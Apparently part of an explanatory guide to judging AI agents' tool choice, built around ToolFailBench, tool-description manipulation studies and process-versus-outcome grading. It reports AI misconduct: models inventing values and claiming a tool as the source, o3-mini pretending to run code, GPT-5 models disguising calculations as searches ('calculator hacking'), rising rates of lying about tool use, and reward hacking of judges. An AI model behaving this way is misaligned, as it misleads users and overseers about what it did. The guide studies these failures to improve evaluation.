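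Tool choice may still make a difference to students. None of the five ratings was about accuracy, and the participants were playing the part of a student whose report they had just received, so they had no memories of that student's study habits or grades to check an answer against.

All these models are about two years old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current assistants. The reason for the gap still applies, because a stronger model retains more information from training and makes better use of its prompt, which gives it more ways to answer well after a useless tool call.

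### ToolFailBench and its traps

Soni's ToolFailBench, published in July 2026, covers newer models and makes it harder for them to answer well without the right tool. Its tasks come from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate, and the model has nine tools in each field. Each of the 750 tasks that require a tool asks for a specific value, and the tool returns an invented one that differs from what the model probably remembers, so a model that relies on its memory answers wrongly. For example, a tool might return a share price of $247.83 when the training data would suggest about $180. The instructions for finance forbid answering such questions from memory.

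Each run on these tasks gets one of four labels. "Correct" means the model called the expected tool and used the result. "Tool-Skip" means it made no valid call. "Result-Ignore" means it called the tool but didn't use the result, and "Output-Fabrication" means it added invented data. A set of fixed rules and two judge models each choose a label, and the run gets the majority label.

| Model | Correct | Tool-Skip | Result-Ignore | Output-Fabrication |
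|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.3% | 19.9% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.8% | 17.5% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% |

For the first four models, between 72% and 96% of the failures were Tool-Skip, meaning the model did not call the tool. The much older Llama model more often called the tool and then ignored the result. Stronger models have appeared since and were not tested.

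The judges apply the Tool-Skip label when the model calls no tool, calls a different tool from the expected one, or refuses to answer. The fixed rules only check whether any call ran, so they would probably label a wrong tool call Result-Ignore because the answer would lack the expected value. The two judges can outvote the rules, however. The shop assistant's run C, which made a useless search, and run D, which made no call, would therefore receive the same label, and a developer has to look at the calls to tell them apart.

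Two other models, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b, completed no valid tool calls on these tasks, and Soni left them out of the ranking. Several of their answers still named a tool as the source and gave plausible values. The software that reads the model's output may have missed some of Mistral's calls. Either way, a user who saw only the answer would think the model had looked the value up.

The shop's developer can set the same kind of trap by changing May's refunds from $4,180 to $6,310 in a test copy of the database and repeating the manager's question. An assistant that queries the orders, as in run A, will report the new figure, while one that behaves as in run C will probably still say "About $4,200". The developer can then spot the bad choice from the answer, even without seeing the tool calls.

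### Matching the pattern to a cause

A team should compare the verdicts on tool choice and answer quality run by run, because it can't tell from the totals alone which runs had a poor choice and a good answer.

| Tool choice | Answer | Likely causes | First check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable | Right | The assistant used its memory or text already in the conversation, or guessed well; or the judge rejected a valid alternative | Change the data in a test copy and repeat the request |
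| Suitable | Wrong | Wrong arguments, faulty data or a misread result | Read the arguments, then the result, then the answer |
| Unsuitable | Wrong | The assistant misunderstood the request or didn't have the right tool | Look at the list of tools it received |
| Unsuitable in the same way on many requests | Right or wrong | A misleading tool description | Rewrite the description and repeat the requests |

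Run C belongs in the first row. Run B, which added pending refunds to the total, belongs in the second. A run would belong in the third row if the assistant searched the help pages for May's refund total, found an article that mentions a $50 limit, and answered "$50".

The model's memory can also cause failures in the second row. In ToolFailBench, the median model ignored the tool's result in 12.2% of the finance tasks but only 0.7% of the cybersecurity ones. These figures use the fixed rules and exclude the two Llama models. Soni suggests that models may rely on memory for share prices and company valuations. If the shop's assistant calls `query_orders` and then reports a different total, the developer should check whether the reported total appeared earlier in the conversation.

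Counting the runs in each group also shows how much a better choice of tools could help. Suppose the shop's team judges 200 runs, with these invented results:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Suitable tool** | 144 | 16 | 160 |
| **Unsuitable tool** | 24 | 16 | 40 |

The assistant answers correctly in 84% of all runs and in 90% of those with a suitable tool. If the 40 runs without one also reached 90%, 36 of them would be right instead of 24, and overall accuracy would rise to 90%. That is probably optimistic, because the requests that led to bad choices may also be harder to answer. Even then, 20 answers would still be wrong for reasons other than the choice of tool.

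The 24 right answers reached with an unsuitable tool already count towards the 84%, so fixing the tool choice in those runs wouldn't raise accuracy. It would still be worth doing if the underlying figures change from month to month, since a remembered or guessed total will soon be wrong.

### When the description is at fault

*Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) tested the effect of editing the descriptions of tools that all seemed suitable for a request. Adding assertive wording, a claim that the tool was actively maintained, or an example of its use could substantially shift the models' choices. The model can't check such claims because it never sees the tool's code.

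*Advertising to Agents* (2026) describes a controlled way to measure such effects. The model receives a request and two tools, and must call exactly one of the tools. The researchers edit one tool's description, for instance by adding praise, and compare how often the model chooses that tool with and without the edit. An increase from 50% to 60% is an effect of 10 percentage points. In the preregistered studies, both descriptions give the same account of what the tool does, and neutral filler evens out their length. The praise may be that a tool is "world-class", popular with developers or recommended by experts, or that it will delight users.

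In two sets of trials, the praised tool is the worse choice. In one set, it lacks a capability the task needs, and in the other, it requests access to data the task doesn't need. A judge applying the capable standard should fail the first choice but would pass the second, so the judge needs a separate question about excessive access.

The shop's developer could run a similar test with 100 questions about the return period, which both `get_refund_policy` and `search_help_pages` can answer. Suppose the assistant picks the policy tool 70 times, but only 52 times after the developer adds "trusted and highly rated" to the description of the help search. Under the capable standard, the score is 100% both times. If the policy tool is the better source, the score under the best-tool standard falls from 70% to 52%, even though the model is the same and the tools still do the same things. A team that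 compares two models by the best-tool standard should therefore give both identical tool descriptions.

A bad tool description can also mislead the judge. If `search_help_pages` is described as returning "all shop information", a judge who trusts the description will pass the search in run C. The developer would then see a suitable choice and an unsupported answer, and might try to fix how the assistant reads results. Someone who knows what each tool actually returns should check the descriptions first.

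Soni's instructions for the finance tasks are a good model for clearer ones. They specify when to use each tool, when to avoid it and which tool, if any, to use instead. The entry for `get_quote`, which returns a current share price, rules out questions about past prices and names `get_historical_prices` for those. For the shop, the developer could write: "Searches articles written for customers. Contains no orders, payments or refund totals. Use `query_orders` for those."

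### Whether to grade the steps at all

Grading the steps may seem pointless if the answer is what users care about, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes a strong case for looking mainly at results. Testers often want to check that an agent made specific tool calls in a set order, but Anthropic found such tests too rigid because agents regularly find valid approaches that testers didn't expect. Its advice is often to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took".

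One of its examples is a flight-booking task from τ², in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written but came up with a better solution for the user. This is weaker support for grading results than it seems, because τ² already grades results. The testers didn't foresee a good result, which can happen as easily as not foreseeing a good way of reaching one. An airline might also want to know that its assistant exploits loopholes, even when doing so helps the passenger.

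In practice, Anthropic also grades some steps. Its sample test for a refund request requires the agent to verify the customer's identity, process a refund of no more than $100 and send a confirmation. For Claude for Chrome, an assistant that works in a web browser, Anthropic built tests that check the choice of tool. Extracting the page's text is the efficient way to summarise a Wikipedia article, but the text of a crowded Amazon page is so long that screenshots use fewer tokens. The agent might finish the task with either tool, so checking only the result could miss the wasted tokens.

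Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* similarly advises against enforcing a rigid sequence of tools on complex tasks. It recommends checks based on outcomes, but in its example a judge model decides whether the agent's steps solved the problem "successfully and safely". The judge has to look at the steps to establish that they were safe, so this check isn't based on the outcome alone.

*Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposing case that, in fields such as medicine, finance and law, a correct answer can hide skipped steps, outdated knowledge or pretended tool use. It proposes that people write a checklist of yes-or-no questions about the run alongside the task. A judge model then reads the whole run and answers the questions. The compliance score is the share answered yes, and teams can give riskier steps more weight.

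One of their tasks asks about the Formula One race that followed the one where Kimi Räikkönen told his team to leave him alone. The agent has to add up the points that drivers older than 28 scored in that later race. The checklist has 12 questions, such as whether the agent searched for the season's calendar and whether it used a code interpreter for the final sum. The table compares this task with the 15 they took from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, using the weighted compliance score out of 100.

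| Model | Race task: compliance | Race task: answer | GAIA tasks: compliance | GAIA tasks: right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | Right | 82.6 | 53.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 97 | Wrong | 70.2 | 33.3% |
| o3-mini | 25 | Wrong | 44.3 | 40.0% |

GPT-4.1 lost marks because it did the final sum itself instead of running code. GPT-4.1-mini followed nearly every step but made reasoning errors about which drivers to count. On the GAIA tasks, o3-mini got one more right than GPT-4.1-mini, although it followed the expected process much less closely. These are old models and the sample is tiny, so the table only illustrates how a model's tool-use score and the quality of its answers can differ.

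GPT-4.1's lost marks are a poor argument for grading steps, because the final sum had five numbers and a capable model doesn't need a code interpreter for that. Gritta and colleagues answer that the step was mandatory, whether or not it should have been. Some workplaces might have such a rule. A bank's accounting department, for example, might insist that totals be calculated with a tool. The rule is a fair reason to fail an agent that knew about it, but a poor one if it appears only in the checklist.

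The checklist also has some of the rigidity that Anthropic criticises, although it accepts several tools for most steps and is therefore much more flexible than an exact sequence. An agent that learned the next race from a page about the Räikkönen race, and never searched for the calendar, would lose a mark for a sensible shortcut. Gritta and colleagues acknowledge that a surprising gap between compliance and accuracy may mean that the agent has found a new route, and they recommend reading those runs closely.

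Two other observations are better evidence. Some agents found all or part of a GAIA answer directly on the web, where the benchmark had leaked, so they could be right without doing the research. In the race task, o3-mini pretended to run code. A test of the result gives full marks to an agent that found the leaked answer, and it can't distinguish an agent that pretended to run code from one that made an honest mistake.

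The objection to rigid sequences only weakly applies to a verdict based on the capable standard, because that standard accepts any sequence of tools that could have supplied what the request needed.

How much weight the steps deserve depends on whether the team can check the result. For the refund total, the team can set a trap in a test database and grade only the answer. For a question such as "Why do so many customers return this jacket?", no one knows the right answer in advance and a plausible explanation is easy to invent, so the team has to check whether the assistant consulted anything that could support its explanation. Steps that can do harm need checking even when the result is fine, because an assistant that pays the right refund without verifying the customer's identity could pay an impostor the next time.

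### Using the verdicts for training

A developer can also use verdicts on tool choice to train a model, which makes any flaw in the rubric more serious. Fawzi and colleagues had GPT-4o produce runs and GPT-4.1 judge them, then kept only the runs that passed every criterion. They trained small models on these runs in two stages, first on the opening reasoning and the first tool call, then on the later steps and the answer.

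The rubric suits the first stage poorly because a run passes tool relevance if at least one tool was suitable. If GPT-4o called an unsuitable tool first and a suitable one later, the run could pass the filter, and the first stage would train the small model to copy the unsuitable call. The filter also discarded runs with a good first call but a vague answer, which would have been good examples for that stage. Judging the first call separately would solve both problems.

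SCRIBE training improved the answers more clearly than the choice of tools. After training, ToolACE-8B passed actionability in 27 more of the 192 runs, but tool relevance in only seven more. Across all the small models, the improvement in tool relevance was statistically significant. However, GPT-4.1 both selected the training examples and graded the trained models, so some of the improvement may reflect GPT-4.1's grading biases. The researchers also report no model trained on unfiltered examples, so the filter's contribution is unknown.

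The risk grows when a model earns a reward for each good verdict, because training then favours any behaviour that earns it. NIST, the US standards agency, describes reward hacking as models converging on unintended solutions that provide a high reward. Under SCRIBE's rule, for example, a model could earn the reward for tool relevance by calling every tool on every question.

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a real case of reward hacking in which GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking". It was the most frequent misaligned behaviour recorded for GPT-5.1 in the study, and the only new kind of misalignment OpenAI identified in the ChatGPT conversations it analysed from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

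The behaviour persisted in later models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured 11.0 cases per 100,000 assistant turns for GPT-5.2 and 35.2 for GPT-5.4. They had predicted only 1.7 for GPT-5.4, based on having it continue the openings of earlier conversations. They attribute most of that error to differences between the simulation and the real product. Even so, an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed the behaviour before GPT-5.1's release.

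Most of the checks on tool use could miss such a call. Suppose a user asks for 15% of $80, and the model gets $12 by typing the calculation into its browser. The answer is right and the call succeeds. A judge applying the capable standard should pass the choice, since the browser did supply the result. A test of necessity would catch the needless call, but only a check of what the model told the user would reveal that it pretended to search. Williams and colleagues track lying about tools as a separate category, and its rate rose from 65.0 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.2 to 206.8 for GPT-5.4.

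A team that trains on tool selection verdicts should keep a set of requests out of training, have people label the runs on those requests, and use a different judge for the final evaluation than the one used in training. It should also track answer quality during training. If the selection score keeps rising while the answers stay the same or get worse, someone should read the newly passing runs to see whether the model is choosing better tools or has found a way to satisfy the judge without doing so.
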